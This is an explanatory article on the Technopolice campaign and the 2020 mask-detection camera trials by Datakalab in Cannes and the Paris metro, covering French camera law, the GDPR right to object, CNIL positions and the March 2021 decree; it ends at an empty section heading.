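# Technopolice and the mask detection cameras in Cannes and the Paris metro

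## Technopolice, the mask rule and French camera law in 2020

Technopolice is a French campaign against automated surveillance in cities. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, launched it in September 2019, six months before France's Covid-19 lockdown. In the spring of 2020, a start-up called Datakalab supplied software that counted masked and unmasked faces in the markets and buses of Cannes and in the Paris metro station Châtelet-Les Halles. The French data protection authority, the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), objected to such cameras, and the metro's operator, the RATP, withdrew its trial. In March 2021, the government issued a decree authorising the use of cameras to count masks for one year. The campaign holds that small, apparently harmless uses like these make much wider surveillance seem normal.

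### The association and its campaign

*Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre* (Lecoquierre, 2021), an interview with the researcher and activist Félix Tréguer, describes La Quadrature du Net as an association that fights for digital freedoms. In 2019 the association campaigned against the "Safe City", a label for projects that link cameras, sensors and police databases. The Technopolice manifesto listed these projects by town. Police in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris were testing video analysis software. In Saint-Étienne a start-up was working with the town hall on microphones that would alert the police to suspicious noises, and in Nice and Marseille large contractors such as Thales and Engie were promoting broader schemes. According to the manifesto, dozens of human rights organisations launched the campaign, though La Quadrature du Net usually presents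 it as its own. In practice the association works with local collectives in places including Marseille, Montpellier and Forcalquier.

Much of Technopolice's work consists of obtaining public documents. Town councils decide on surveillance software in ordinary sessions and buy it through public tenders, and few residents hear about it. French law lets anyone request such documents from an administration, and if it refuses, the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs gives an opinion. In a later brochure on the technology, La Quadrature du Net describes a case in Moirans, a small town in the Isère. The association asked for the user manual of the town's video analysis software, made by the Israeli company Briefcam. The town refused, citing trade secrets. The commission found that the town could release the manual, but the town refused again. The association sued, and the town handed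 over the manual before the court ruled. In a separate case, the administrative court in Grenoble later found the town's use of the software illegal, which La Quadrature du Net announced as a great victory.

Campaigners pool their findings on a public forum and on a shared writing platform nicknamed the "Carré". They also file complaints and go to court. The largest complaint, described in La Quadrature du Net's *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice* (2022), went to the CNIL on 24 September 2022 and named the interior minister. Amnesty International (2025) records that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, twice suspended police drones after legal actions by La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights league. The court issued one of those orders in May 2020, when the mask cameras were in the news.

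La Quadrature du Net openly takes a side in the debate, and its brochure calls for a complete ban on algorithms that analyse human activity for the police. The contracts and manuals it has uncovered are more trustworthy than its opinionated descriptions.

### Cameras, software and faces

Algorithmic video surveillance ("vidéosurveillance algorithmique", or VSA) is software that automatically analyses camera images to detect people, objects or behaviour. The software processes an image only as a grid of coloured pixels. Its makers train it on examples to match patterns of pixels to labels such as "car", "suitcase" or "human", and it then looks for those patterns in new footage. It can do this live and send an alert, or search recordings afterwards.

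The technology appeals to cities that have more cameras than their staff can watch. The La Quadrature du Net brochure quotes Christian Estrosi, mayor of Nice, as saying that the city had 4,500 cameras but not 4,500 people to watch them. Marseille wrote in its 2018 tender documents that its operators could not monitor every feed.

With an ordinary camera, a person has to examine the footage, as when an officer searches the day's recording after a theft. Software can analyse the images automatically. The CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) gives the example of a transport operator that measures crowding in a metro so that it can direct passengers to the emptiest trains. The program has to detect people in the picture but does not need to identify them. Facial recognition goes further and identifies them. French police can submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps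 taken from a street camera, to facial recognition software. The software measures the distances between facial features, turns them into a "signature" and compares it with those of about 8 million people whose photographs are in the TAJ, the national criminal records file.

A mask counter looks most like the metro example. It finds a face, sorts it into one of two classes and adds one to a total. Facial recognition, by contrast, falls under the stricter rules for biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits that allows or confirms their unique identification. La Quadrature du Net and the CNIL disagree about how much other video software belongs under those rules.

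The association, the national human rights commission (CNCDH) and the CNIL also define the technology differently. The association's brochure defines algorithmic video surveillance as software "used by the police". The CNCDH's definition is nearly as narrow. Its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), written with the Paris Olympics in mind, describes software that detects possible threats to public safety in real time. The CNIL includes any video device whose software automatically analyses images to detect shapes or objects or to follow movements. This definition easily covers a program that measures for a town hall what share of shoppers wear masks, which fits the other two poorly.

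The campaign's argument depends on the wider definition, because a mask counter can only lead to police software if the two have something important in common. La Quadrature du Net says they share algorithms, since the same code that finds an object lying in the road will find a person sleeping on the pavement. That is plausible for detection, but facial recognition also needs a set of reference faces to compare against. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, made a milder version of the point in its guidelines 3/2019, warning that tools that turn traditional cameras into smart ones increase the risk that someone will reuse the footage for another purpose.

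### Lockdown and the mask rule

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020 and began to ease it on 11 May. From that day, everyone aged eleven or over had to wear a mask on public transport. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-545 du 11 mai 2020* (2020) applied this rule to vehicles, stations and stops in the street. Anyone who did not comply was to be turned away or led out. The transport ministry (MTES) summary, *Dispositions applicables dans les services de transports à compter du 2 juin* (2020), lists a fine of 135 euros and shows that the rule continued unchanged into June.

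Markets came under a different article of the decree, which had no mask rule. It allowed the prefect, the state's representative in each department, to close a market whose organisers could not ensure distancing and the other hygiene measures. National law required masks on buses, so a count of bare faces there measured how far passengers were obeying it. In a market, the count measured legal compliance only if a local rule required masks.

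Companies were quick to offer help. *Point d'étape sur les activités de la CNIL* (Valérie Peugeot, 2020), a review of the authority's work during the pandemic, describes a "myriad" of proposals and lists cameras to take temperatures, detect masks and check that people kept their distance. Some suppliers added software to existing cameras, and others installed new ones. They had adapted most of the technology from public health, marketing and security.

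### What the internal security code allowed

The main French rules on public cameras are in the internal security code (Code de la sécurité intérieure). Article L. 251-2 lists the purposes for which a public authority may film the street. The current version, which the CNIL's *La vidéoprotection « classique »* (2024) sets out in full, has eleven entries:

- protecting public buildings and their surroundings
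- safeguarding sites useful to national defence
- regulating transport flows
- recording traffic offences
- preventing assault, theft and drug dealing in places particularly exposed to them, along with certain customs offences
- preventing terrorism
- preventing natural or technological risks
- rescuing people and fighting fires
- keeping amusement parks safe
- checking that vehicles have insurance
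- preventing and recording the dumping of waste

Parliament has amended the code since 2020, so the current list is only a guide to the rules in force that spring. None of its entries mentions disease or masks. A town hall's lawyer might have cited "natural risks" or "transport flows", but neither fits a mask count well. In places open to the public, such as shops and stations, the code allows cameras only for the safety of people and property where there is a particular risk of assault or theft, or a possible risk of terrorism.

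Breaches of these limits can be punished. *La vidéoprotection* (Delescluse and Conerardy, 2026), a lawyers' guide for mayors, cites a municipal employee who entered the town's camera centre without permission and wrote parking tickets from the footage. The prefect had authorised the system to protect people, property and buildings and to regulate traffic, but not to enforce parking rules. The employee received a six-month exclusion from his post, two months of it suspended, and in 2019 the administrative appeal court in Bordeaux judged the penalty proportionate. A departmental commission gives its opinion before the prefect authorises a system. The authorisation lasts five years and can be renewed, and the operator must normally erase the images within a month.

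These rules cover filming, watching and storing images, but in 2020 the code had no specific provisions on software that analyses them. Peugeot pointed out that, as a result, nobody above the level of the organisations that chose to install such cameras had assessed or debated their usefulness. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the CNIL had already stated in 2018 that the existing framework, written for fixed and body-worn cameras and for the simple viewing of images, did not extend to smart cameras.

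La Quadrature du Net reads this gap in the law as a ban and calls the technology entirely illegal, whatever the use. The CNIL distinguishes between uses. It holds that under Article 34 of the Constitution, only Parliament can authorise the most intrusive systems, especially those that the authorities use to detect and prosecute offences. In its view, other uses can go ahead under general data protection law if they meet that law's conditions.

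The CNIL's reading of the law has proved more accurate. CNIL (2024) accepted that investigators may run analysis software on recorded images in judicial inquiries, under rules in the code of criminal procedure. Delescluse and Conerardy, writing in May 2026, still treat the automatic detection of offences as forbidden without a specific law, and anonymous statistics as permitted under strict conditions. The Moirans judgment shows that the association can still win against an individual town.

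### A filmed face and the right to object

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2014, under the directive that came before the GDPR, that this includes a recognisable face on surveillance video. Delescluse and Conerardy explain that identification only has to be objectively possible, whether or not the operator wants to identify anyone.

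The Conseil d'État reasoned similarly about the drones police used to monitor Paris after lockdown. In its order of 18 May 2020, which Peugeot summarises, it found that the drones could zoom in and identify people, so the rules on personal data applied. The police were not following those rules, and the court ordered the state to stop the flights immediately.

Whether data protection law applies also depends on automation. The CNIL decided that the law does not cover a guard who checks temperatures at a door with a handheld thermometer and records nothing, but does cover a thermal camera that does the same job. By that logic, the law presumably would not have covered an employee counting masks with a clicker at a ticket barrier. The CNIL considers that cameras process personal data even if they store no images and produce only statistics, so the GDPR still applies to them, though the CNIL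 allows them an exemption from some duties under certain conditions.

The GDPR's right to object caused most of the trouble for the mask cameras. Under Article 21, people can object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that an organisation justifies by a public interest task or by its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. With a customer database, the company can simply find the person's record and take it out of use, but a camera in a corridor films whoever walks past. To leave out someone who had objected, the software would first have to recognise them, which is more intrusive than counting them. The CNIL adds that the right sometimes contradicts the aim of the system. A count of people without masks, for example, would be of little use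 if those people could opt out.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU or a member state restrict the right to object, along with several other rights, by a legislative measure. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate to one of a list of aims, which includes public health. According to the CNIL, a decree is enough in France unless the use amounts to policing, which requires an act of Parliament. The decree must show that the processing is legitimate and proportionate, explain why people cannot have the right to object, and give them suitable safeguards in exchange. The CNIL has since accepted that local councils can adopt such a text within their own powers. The internal security code now excludes the right to object for ordinary public cameras.

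In the spring of 2020, no text of this kind existed for cameras that counted masks. In a notice of 17 June, the CNIL said such systems needed one wherever people could not in practice object.

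## Cannes: counting masks in markets and on buses

Cannes had a large camera network before the pandemic, and its town hall had already advertised plans to automate it. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique à Cannes*, a thread on the Technopolice forum, quotes the town's website on software that Mayor David Lisnard chose for the municipal police in 2016. The software was supposed to follow a person or vehicle across all the town's cameras in real time, detect violent behaviour, and count and recognise people. The thread puts the network at 524 cameras, one for every 140 residents. The town did not specify whether the software was running, or on how many cameras.

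### From three markets to the Palm Bus network

The mask trial began in three Cannes markets on 25 April 2020, while France was still in lockdown. The town then extended it to Palm Bus buses. *Cannes trials software to monitor mask-wearing* (Wray, 2020) reported the extension on 11 May, the day the lockdown eased, but the BBC's *Coronavirus France* had mentioned cameras on buses the week before. Bloomberg's *Paris Tests Face-Mask Recognition Software on Metro Riders* (2020) placed the Cannes cameras in a single market and at bus stops, which is probably a mistake, since the BBC printed a picture of a camera on board a bus.

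Municipal staff followed the results on a dashboard through the day. A spokesperson told Wray that the town wanted objective figures so that it could act quickly against the virus. Cannes also used the data to predict demand for masks, which it was planning to give free to all its residents.

In *Le cadre juridique des dispositifs détectant le port du masque*, a legal analysis of mask detection on public transport, Ramel and Conerardy (2021) argued that the most obvious way to get passengers to wear masks was to hand them out free at the entrance. They added that if an operator still wanted a figure for mask wearing, a bus driver could estimate it without a camera.

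### Datakalab's earlier business

Brothers Xavier and Lucas Fischer founded Datakalab in 2017. Before the pandemic, the company sold video analysis to shops and malls that wanted to know more about their customers. According to *Mask Monitor*, a May 2020 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the retail systems recorded customers' age and gender, how long they stayed in certain areas and whether they were smiling. *How to optimize customer experience with artificial intelligence*, the trade fair Maison&Objet's announcement of a talk by Xavier Fischer, describes the start-up as a specialist in measuring audiences' facial expressions. Counting masks was a modest change of product, because the software still had to find faces and then had the simpler task of detecting whether each one was masked.

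In May 2020, Fischer told The Verge that Datakalab never sold its technology for security purposes and that every sales contract forbade customers to use the data for surveillance. Mediapart's *Paris metro system tests CCTV system to monitor wearing of masks* reports his remarks.

Datakalab's position had shifted by the following year. *Pour un usage responsable et acceptable par la société des technologies* (Mis, 2021), a report to the prime minister on security technologies, includes a submission in which the company asked for a new law on computer vision, particularly for security, and attached draft amendments to the internal security code. The company suggested that statistics drawn from video could help decide where to position officers in the street and on public transport, and noted that the same technology could detect situations and behaviour. It still ruled out using facial recognition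 itself. Technopolice could fairly cite the submission, since Datakalab used its own mask counter as the main example of why the law should change.

### From a face to a count

The same submission contains the fullest description of the mask counter, although it does not name Cannes. A small computer attached to the camera analysed the video on the spot, in these steps:

1. The software looked for faces in an image.
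2. A model trained to tell masked faces from bare ones put each face into one of the two classes.
3. The software discarded the image from memory and kept only totals: how many people had passed the camera, and how many of them wore a mask.
4. It sent the totals to the authorities at intervals, which *Mask Monitor* gives as 15 minutes.

Jones (2020) wrote in *Masks and AI* that each bus connected to the internet and sent the day's data when it returned to its depot.

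The privacy claims all come from Datakalab, which said that it neither stored nor transmitted images and that the software was not facial recognition. This is plausible, because counting masks does not require keeping the images. Datakalab also reported that the CNIL, which it had contacted in April 2020, welcomed the rapid anonymisation and the absence of tracking. That is the company's own summary of the regulator's reply, and press reports on Cannes mention no independent inspection of the devices.

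At least one of the claims was overstated. Fischer told Bloomberg, "We don't collect data, we don't store it," but Datakalab itself accepted in its submission to Mis that this kind of computer vision processes personal data. Ramel and Conerardy said some suppliers had told transport authorities that it did not.

### The 74% figure

On 11 May the town's figure for compliance was 74%. The BBC had earlier reported 70% for one market. Wray presented the 74% as the share of people in Cannes who were obeying the mask rules, but the cameras could not establish that. They filmed market shoppers, who were under no national mask rule, and bus passengers, whose rule only took effect on the day the figure appeared.

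Neither the town nor Datakalab seems to have explained how they arrived at the number. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many faces it is based on, which days and places it covers, how often the software mistook a scarf or a hand for a mask, and whether the software counted people or detections.

Video consists of many still images per second, and a program that examines each one separately will find the same face repeatedly. In a hypothetical case, 100 people walk past a camera that takes 10 images a second. The 80 who wear masks walk briskly and are visible for 2 seconds each, while the 20 without masks walk slowly and are visible for 4 seconds each.

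| | People | Seconds in view | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 80 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Unmasked | 20 | 4 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | | 2,400 |

Dividing 1,600 by 2,400 gives 67% masked, although the true share is 80%. The frame rate makes no difference, because it multiplies both groups equally. In general, if *p* is the true share of people in masks, and the two groups stay in view for *t*ₘ and *t*ᵤ seconds, the program will report

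*p·t*ₘ / (*p·t*ₘ + (1 − *p*)·*t*ᵤ)

which equals *p* only when both groups stay equally long (or when everyone, or no one, wears a mask). Analysing fewer images does not help. Even with one image every 15 minutes, a person who is in view for twice as long is twice as likely to be in it.

If the 74% came from counting detections, the error could be large. The true share of people wearing masks would be about 85% if people without masks stayed in view twice as long as the others, and about 59% if people with masks stayed twice as long. The error would be worse on buses, where someone riding to the end of the line is in view for far longer than someone who gets off after two stops. An epidemiologist might prefer a figure weighted by time to the percentage of people wearing masks, because a bare face matters more the longer it stays in a crowded bus.

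To count people properly, the software has to match each face from one image to the next for the few seconds the person is in view, but it does not need a name or a reference photograph. Opinions differ on whether following people involves biometric data. La Quadrature du Net (2024) argues that retracing a traveller's path through a station does, while the CNIL accepts in its *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020) that mask counts are not meant to process such data.

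Datakalab's description suggests that its software made links of this kind. The company spoke of the number of *people* passing a camera. It also offered an opt-out in which people could shake their head at the camera and the software would delete their line of data. To detect a head shake, the program would have had to watch one face over several images, and it would have needed a separate entry for that person to delete. This is hard to reconcile with a system that does no tracking, unless "tracking" means following people from one camera to another. It is unclear whether the Cannes cameras had the opt-out.

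### Did the system alert the police?

The town and its supplier gave conflicting accounts of what happened when people broke the rules. The town's spokesperson told Wray that the system sent automatic alerts to the city authorities and the police when it detected breaches of the mask and distancing rules. The town might respond "with benevolence and pedagogy and, if needed, with coercion". The BBC also reported the automatic alerts as fact, and Jones repeated this in June.

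Fischer, however, said the only goal was to publish daily statistics on mask wearing. He told Bloomberg that data reached the authorities after a 15-minute delay, though the article was mainly about Datakalab's trial with the RATP in Paris. Privacy International's *France adds mask detection to CCTV capabilities*, a summary of a Slate article covering both Paris and Cannes, states that the software would not be used to identify, rebuke or fine anyone.

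The technical details support Fischer's account, at least for individuals. A shopper without a mask would be gone after 15 minutes, and if Jones is right about the depots, nobody could have received a live alert from a bus. (Jones does not seem to have noticed that the two halves of the article conflict.) The system may instead have sent an alert when the rate of mask wearing in a particular market dropped too low, which would reconcile most of the evidence and fit Wray's mention of alerts that kept staff informed of "trends". The town could then have sent police officers to the market without the software pointing out a person. But this is a guess, and no one has published the alert settings or an example of an alert.

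Even an alert based only on totals would have mattered legally. Ramel and Conerardy explain that an operator cannot justify mask detection as statistics if the results may also guide checks by municipal police or ticket inspectors. They object to vague purposes, because the GDPR requires an organisation to state its purposes clearly when it collects the data, but they do not say that checks are forbidden in themselves. In Cannes, the supplier mentioned only statistics, while the town also mentioned coercion. If the spokesperson described the system correctly, the town was also using it in a way that, according to Fischer, Datakalab's contracts were supposed to prevent.

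### The mayor's defence

Lisnard defended the trial by saying that the technology did not identify people and only supplied "mathematical analysis to meet people's needs". This was a broadly fair description of the mask count, but it did not address the question of the police or the right to object.

When Wray asked about civil liberties, the town's spokesperson said that Cannes was the leading city in France for surveillance cameras and was proud of it. The spokesperson added that every citizen knew about the policy, and that they had just re-elected Lisnard with 88% of the vote, which showed "a total approval of this decision".

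The town had publicised its cameras for years, and a mayor who wins by such a margin can reasonably claim support for them. But the vote took place in March, before the mask trial began, so nobody was voting on Datakalab's software. People also choose a mayor for many reasons, and visitors who shop in the resort's markets do not vote there. The right to object belongs to each person, so a majority cannot waive it for the rest by electing a mayor.

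The spokesperson also said that in the longer term the town could use Datakalab's algorithm to monitor the number of people and their gender, age, attention and emotion, all in compliance with the GDPR. Datakalab was already selling similar functions to shops. Only the headcount might have helped to control an epidemic. There is no sign that Cannes ever switched these functions on, but the remark is unusually good evidence of how the town thought about the system, because an official volunteered it within three weeks of the start of a trial that was supposed to be about masks.

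### The end of the trial

There is no record of when or why the Cannes trial ended. *Transports publics : le port de masque mesuré par caméra* (Genzwurker-Kastner, 2021), an article for a motoring club, says that the use of such cameras stopped after the CNIL's warning in June 2020, but it does not mention Cannes. Datakalab told Mis that the difficulty of providing a right to object had blocked the deployment of its system, also without naming the town. The Cannes trial most likely stopped in the summer of 2020 for the same reason, but it may simply have finished.

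Digitimes' *Apple acquires Paris-based AI startup Datakalab*, citing the French magazine Challenges, reported in 2024 that Apple had completed its purchase of Datakalab in December 2023 and notified the EU. The price is unknown. Datakalab had about a dozen employees by then and advertised that it could compress computer vision programs so that they ran on small devices, much as the mask counter had.

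Cannes later tried other software. The Star's *AI cameras tested in Cannes ahead of Olympics* (2024) describes 17 experimental cameras at that year's film festival, meant to detect abandoned packages, weapons, people in distress and suspicious behaviour. Lisnard said that the town had been asking for them since 2019 and had received permission only because of changes to surveillance law for the Paris Olympics. The mask trial therefore cannot have started the town's interest in automated cameras, which predates Covid-19.

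## Châtelet-Les Halles: the RATP trial and its withdrawal

The Paris trial put Datakalab's software in Châtelet-Les Halles, a much busier place than a Cannes market, with normal traffic of about 33 million passengers a year according to Bloomberg. The fullest account of the plan is a Le Monde article of 7 May 2020 by Damien Leloup, which a campaigner copied into *RATP*, a thread on the Technopolice forum. Under the plan, Datakalab would run six cameras at first, and eventually twelve, for three months. Display panels in the station and on the platforms would show passengers messages about the cameras. The RATP promised not to store any data or use the images to fine anyone. Xavier Fischer of Datakalab said the analysis took place in the camera's working memory, so anyone who stole a camera would find nothing on it.

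Staff would follow the share of masked riders on a dashboard. The RATP told Bloomberg that it wanted to measure how many people were obeying the rules. According to The Connexion's *Cameras on Paris Metro to check on masks*, it also wanted to know where people wore their masks. Mediapart reported that Datakalab hoped the figures would help the authorities anticipate new outbreaks. Figures from the previous day would have served any of these purposes nearly as well as live ones.

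Reports differ on how quickly the authorities received the figures. Le Monde described a real-time estimate, while Fischer told Bloomberg that the data reached the authorities after 15 minutes. This could mean that the software delayed every count by 15 minutes, in which case most of the passengers counted would have left the station before anyone saw the figure. If it instead sent a total every 15 minutes, as *Mask Monitor* reported, some passengers would have walked past the camera only seconds earlier, and the average count would be seven or eight minutes old. The difference became important later, when the CNIL had to decide what qualifies as a statistic.

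### 6 May or 11 May?

Some accounts date the start of the trial to Wednesday 6 May, while others point to Monday 11 May. Bloomberg reported on 7 May that the test was beginning "this week", which fits the earlier date, and Mediapart repeated Bloomberg's report. Le Monde, also on 7 May, gave the start as 11 May. The Connexion later reported that the study "starts today", in an article that said security checks on transport would begin on Wednesday after two days of leniency, so "today" was Monday 11 May.

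The later date is almost certainly right for the trial itself, because masks became compulsory on public transport that day. Datakalab may well have installed or tested cameras in the previous week, which would explain Bloomberg's earlier date.

### Objecting by a shake of the head

The Connexion also reported, citing the RATP, that passengers who did not wish to be filmed could shake their heads at the camera. The report is credible because Datakalab described the same opt-out in its submission to the prime minister's review of security technologies. It is unknown whether the function worked at Châtelet or whether the messages in the station explained it.

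A head shake could not have prevented the filming, and at best the software deleted the result afterwards. Passengers also had to know about the gesture, spot the camera and shake their heads in front of a crowd. In a draft position of January 2022, which IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras* summarises, the CNIL later rejected opting out by gesture as an excessive constraint on people.

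### What the CNIL said in May and June

The RATP told the CNIL about the trial in advance, but in early May the CNIL was still examining the system and had not given a final opinion. It told the news site NextInpact that the planned anonymisation offered "guarantees" for people's privacy. Bloomberg reported that the CNIL was concerned that someone could re-identify the people analysed, and that it believed the cameras would collect personal data and so fall under the GDPR.

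These statements are in tension, though they do not quite contradict each other. Good anonymisation makes misuse of the results less likely, but it does not exempt the cameras from the law. The RATP could fairly take some encouragement from the first remark, but it did not have clearance.

On 17 June, five weeks into the trial, the CNIL published a general call for vigilance about "intelligent" and thermal cameras. It accepted that slowing the epidemic was a legitimate aim. But according to an English summary by the consultancy Aphaia, it found that most of the devices did not comply with data protection law.

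Peugeot restates the legal argument. Operators needed a specific legal text in either of two situations:

- The device processed sensitive data, such as the body temperature that a thermal camera measures.
- People could not exercise their right to object effectively, which was often the case in public space.

The mask-counting cameras did not take temperatures, so the CNIL's case against them rested on passengers' inability to refuse the analysis. The RATP and Datakalab had both stressed that images would be deleted at once, but immediate deletion did not give someone changing trains at Châtelet a way to refuse.

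Even with a legal text, an operator would still have had to show that the cameras were necessary and proportionate, keep data only for a limited time, and avoid tracking individuals or processing biometric data. The CNIL was also worried about the cameras' wider effects. Peugeot wrote that anonymity in public space is essential to freedoms such as movement, assembly and protest, and that the uncontrolled spread of these cameras could make people feel watched and change how they behave. The Star's *French watchdog warns against Covid-19 smart surveillance* (2020) led with this part of the notice, reporting a risk to "the fabric of democracy". The CNIL was making this claim about a whole range of devices. It would be a large claim to make about the six cameras at Châtelet, which produced a percentage on a dashboard.

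### The withdrawal

The three-month trial would have run until about 11 August. Exactly when the RATP ended it is uncertain, but it was most probably in the second half of June, since the motoring-club article by Genzwurker-Kastner says that the use of mask cameras stopped after the CNIL's June warning. Peugeot's report of 12 November refers to the earlier "suspension" of some trials and gives mask detection as its example.

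Datakalab gave the plainest reason of the three parties. It said it could not find a workable way to provide the right to object, and this blocked deployment. Peugeot wrote that the problems with some devices came to light only after their first use, and that earlier contact with the regulator would have helped. She thought the pandemic had exposed the limits of the GDPR's approach, in which an organisation first judges its own compliance. The RATP explained its thinking most clearly in its later *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL* (2022), where it wrote that it had tried to adapt the right to object in several projects but had found the conditions hard to manage beyond a trial. The note does not mention masks, so it is only indirect evidence of why the RATP stopped in 2020.

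The CNIL appears to have issued a public warning but no order. Peugeot's report, which covers the CNIL's enforcement work in some detail, mentions no inspection of the RATP and no formal demand to stop. It counts 23 inspections linked to the pandemic out of 160 that year, and describes those into police drones and the government's contact-tracing systems. However, suppliers and transport companies had been asking the CNIL for advice about smart cameras, so the RATP may have heard the objection privately before reading it in the notice. In any case, the RATP was a state-owned company that had promised to respect the law in full, and it would have found it awkward to continue the trial.

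Technopolice's role is harder to establish. The forum thread opens with a campaigner's post about a request for documents on "intelligent" cameras at Châtelet and the RATP's reply. Others then discuss a study by a regional planning institute and a video from Deepomatic, a company that said it anonymised faces "irreversibly" for the RATP. One participant reports sending the RATP a further request. These posts all come before the Le Monde article in the thread, so the requests seem to concern earlier cameras. After the article appears, participants ask whether anyone has photographs of the cameras or of the notices to passengers.

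The thread shows that campaigners were already watching the station before the pandemic, but it contains no complaint or lawsuit about the mask counter. The CNIL's account does not connect the withdrawal to the campaign. La Quadrature du Net may have had an indirect influence through its drone case, since Peugeot cites the Conseil d'État's ruling in that case as support for the CNIL's principles. But the CNIL did not need that ruling to see that commuters could not opt out of being filmed in a corridor.

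### The statistical exemption

In July 2022, after a public consultation, the CNIL published a general position on "augmented" cameras in public places. According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, most deployments would need a law or regulation. Statistics were the main exception. ActuIA reported at the time that operators could already use cameras to produce anonymous statistics with no direct operational purpose.

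The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) sets the conditions that the processing must produce only aggregated, anonymous results and that these results must be its purpose. The operator may calculate, display, publish or share the figures and base later decisions on them, but the system cannot have an immediate decision as its purpose.

An operator that meets these conditions also needs a ground for setting aside the right to object. Article 21(6) of the GDPR provides one where the statistics are necessary for a task in the public interest. Failing that, Article 116 of a French decree of 29 May 2019 applies where objections would prevent or seriously hinder the production of the statistics. The CNIL gives three cases: opt-outs would make the results unreliable, no effective opt-out exists, or the only available opt-outs would be more intrusive than the processing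 itself.

Mask counting fits the first case unusually well, because the people most likely to opt out are the ones the operator wants to count. Suppose 1,000 passengers go by and 900 wear masks. If half of the other 100 object and the software drops them, it will report that 900 out of 950, or about 95%, wear masks, when the true share is 90%. The head shake arguably fits the third case too.

### How long must the operator wait?

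The January 2022 draft had been stricter about timing. As the RATP's submission quotes it, the CNIL considered that there must in principle be a delay between capturing the images and using the statistics, so that any measure the operator took would apply to a different group of people from the one it had counted. The draft's example was a shopping centre that adapts its advertising each weekend to the visitor figures of the weekend before.

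The RATP replied on 10 March, the day before the consultation closed. It argued that a week's delay might suit a shopping centre, where customers stay for a long time, but made no sense on a platform, where people only pass through. In its planned trial, a camera outside the train would look through the windows after departure and estimate how full each carriage was. Only a few minutes later, the result would be shown to different people, the passengers waiting further down the line. The RATP asked for a "reasonable" delay that varied with the purpose, and questioned whether pure passenger information needed one at all.

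The RATP largely prevailed on this point. In its later guidance, the CNIL sets no fixed delay and accepts its own metro crowding example as a statistic. The test is whether the system leads to an immediate decision. CNIL (2025), an account of a joint project with the RATP on sensors that measure distance instead of taking ordinary pictures, lists cases that fail this test: an alert that sends a member of staff to an overcrowded area, an advertisement that changes when a jogger runs past, and a gate that shuts off a platform when it reaches capacity. The distinction is a fine one, since a screen that makes passengers walk to another carriage counts as information rather than a decision.

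The RATP's other complaint was about the right to object itself. It said that in a small trial an operator can sometimes offer passengers a route that avoids the cameras, but that this becomes very difficult across a whole network, especially when the system needs everyone's participation to work. The company also thought it unrealistic to obtain a separate legal text for every experiment. It saw a paradox in the draft, which would let shopping centres run more intrusive systems for profit than a public operator could run for its passengers' comfort.

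This is a good argument for headcounts, but the RATP wanted to do much more. The same note describes a project to detect abandoned luggage and then find and follow its owner, and another to detect fights and thefts. The RATP maintained that the existing camera law was enough for security uses like these, and that with the 2024 Olympics approaching, a new law would be disproportionate. The statistical exemption could not have covered any of these uses, since an alert about a fight is useless unless someone acts on it.

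### The Châtelet trial under the 2022 rules

As the RATP described it, the mask trial would probably have qualified. It produced a percentage, it was not meant for fines, and a study of where passengers wear masks does not need immediate results. The public transport operator could plausibly claim a task in the public interest. Châtelet was also busy, and the CNIL now treats a minimum number of people as a necessary but rarely sufficient condition for an anonymous count. If a single passenger passed a camera late at night, the dashboard would show 0% or 100%, and anyone with access to the ordinary security footage could see who it was. This may be the kind of reconstruction that worried the CNIL in May 2020. With its normal traffic of 33 million passengers a year, the whole station would see roughly 1,100 every quarter of an hour if it opens for 20 hours a day, so the problem would mostly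 have arisen at quiet cameras and during the empty weeks after lockdown.

The main doubt about the exemption concerns the dashboard. If a supervisor saw the share of masks fall on one platform and sent staff there, the count would have triggered an intervention, and the exemption would no longer have applied. A delay of 15 minutes would not have changed this, since the CNIL's example of staff sent to a crowded area concerns a group and not a particular person. The RATP ruled out fines but does not seem to have ruled out sending staff. The government later set a minimum of 20 minutes between updates of mask counts, according to the official information site Service-Public.fr.

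The trial would also have had to pass the ordinary test of necessity, where its case looks weaker. Operators must consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and an employee with a clicker could have estimated mask wearing at Châtelet by counting passengers for an hour a day. In 2022, the RATP asked for the cost of alternatives to be considered as well. Twelve cameras would have given better coverage, but neither the RATP nor Datakalab explained what decision required the extra precision.

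Both grounds for setting aside the right to object were already in force in May 2020. Peugeot's summary of the June notice mentions neither, and there is no sign that the RATP relied on them. The government instead drafted a decree to remove the right to object to mask counts on public transport, and the CNIL gave its opinion on the draft in December.

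## The decree of March 2021 and the charge of normalisation

The French government issued decree 2021-269 on 10 March 2021 and published it the next day. It allowed public transport operators to add software to their existing security cameras to measure the share of passengers wearing masks. According to Service-Public.fr's *In transportation, respecting the wearing of masks measured by intelligent video*, the results could serve two purposes: producing compliance statistics and adapting the operator's information and awareness campaigns. Operators could use only fixed cameras in vehicles and in the public parts of the network. They could not store the images or pass them on, and the software had to reduce them immediately to the number of people detected and the percentage wearing masks.

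The decree applied only to transport. In Cannes it would have covered the cameras on the buses but not the ones in the markets, where the trial had started.

The decree removed passengers' right to object. According to Genzwurker-Kastner, it also set aside their rights of access, rectification, erasure and restriction of processing. The draft had excluded only the right to object, but the longer list made little practical difference because, as the CNIL had pointed out, an operator who deletes images within moments cannot honour the other four rights. The permission lasted one year from 11 March 2021. Under the draft, it would also have ended early if the government dropped the mask rule.

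### The CNIL's opinion

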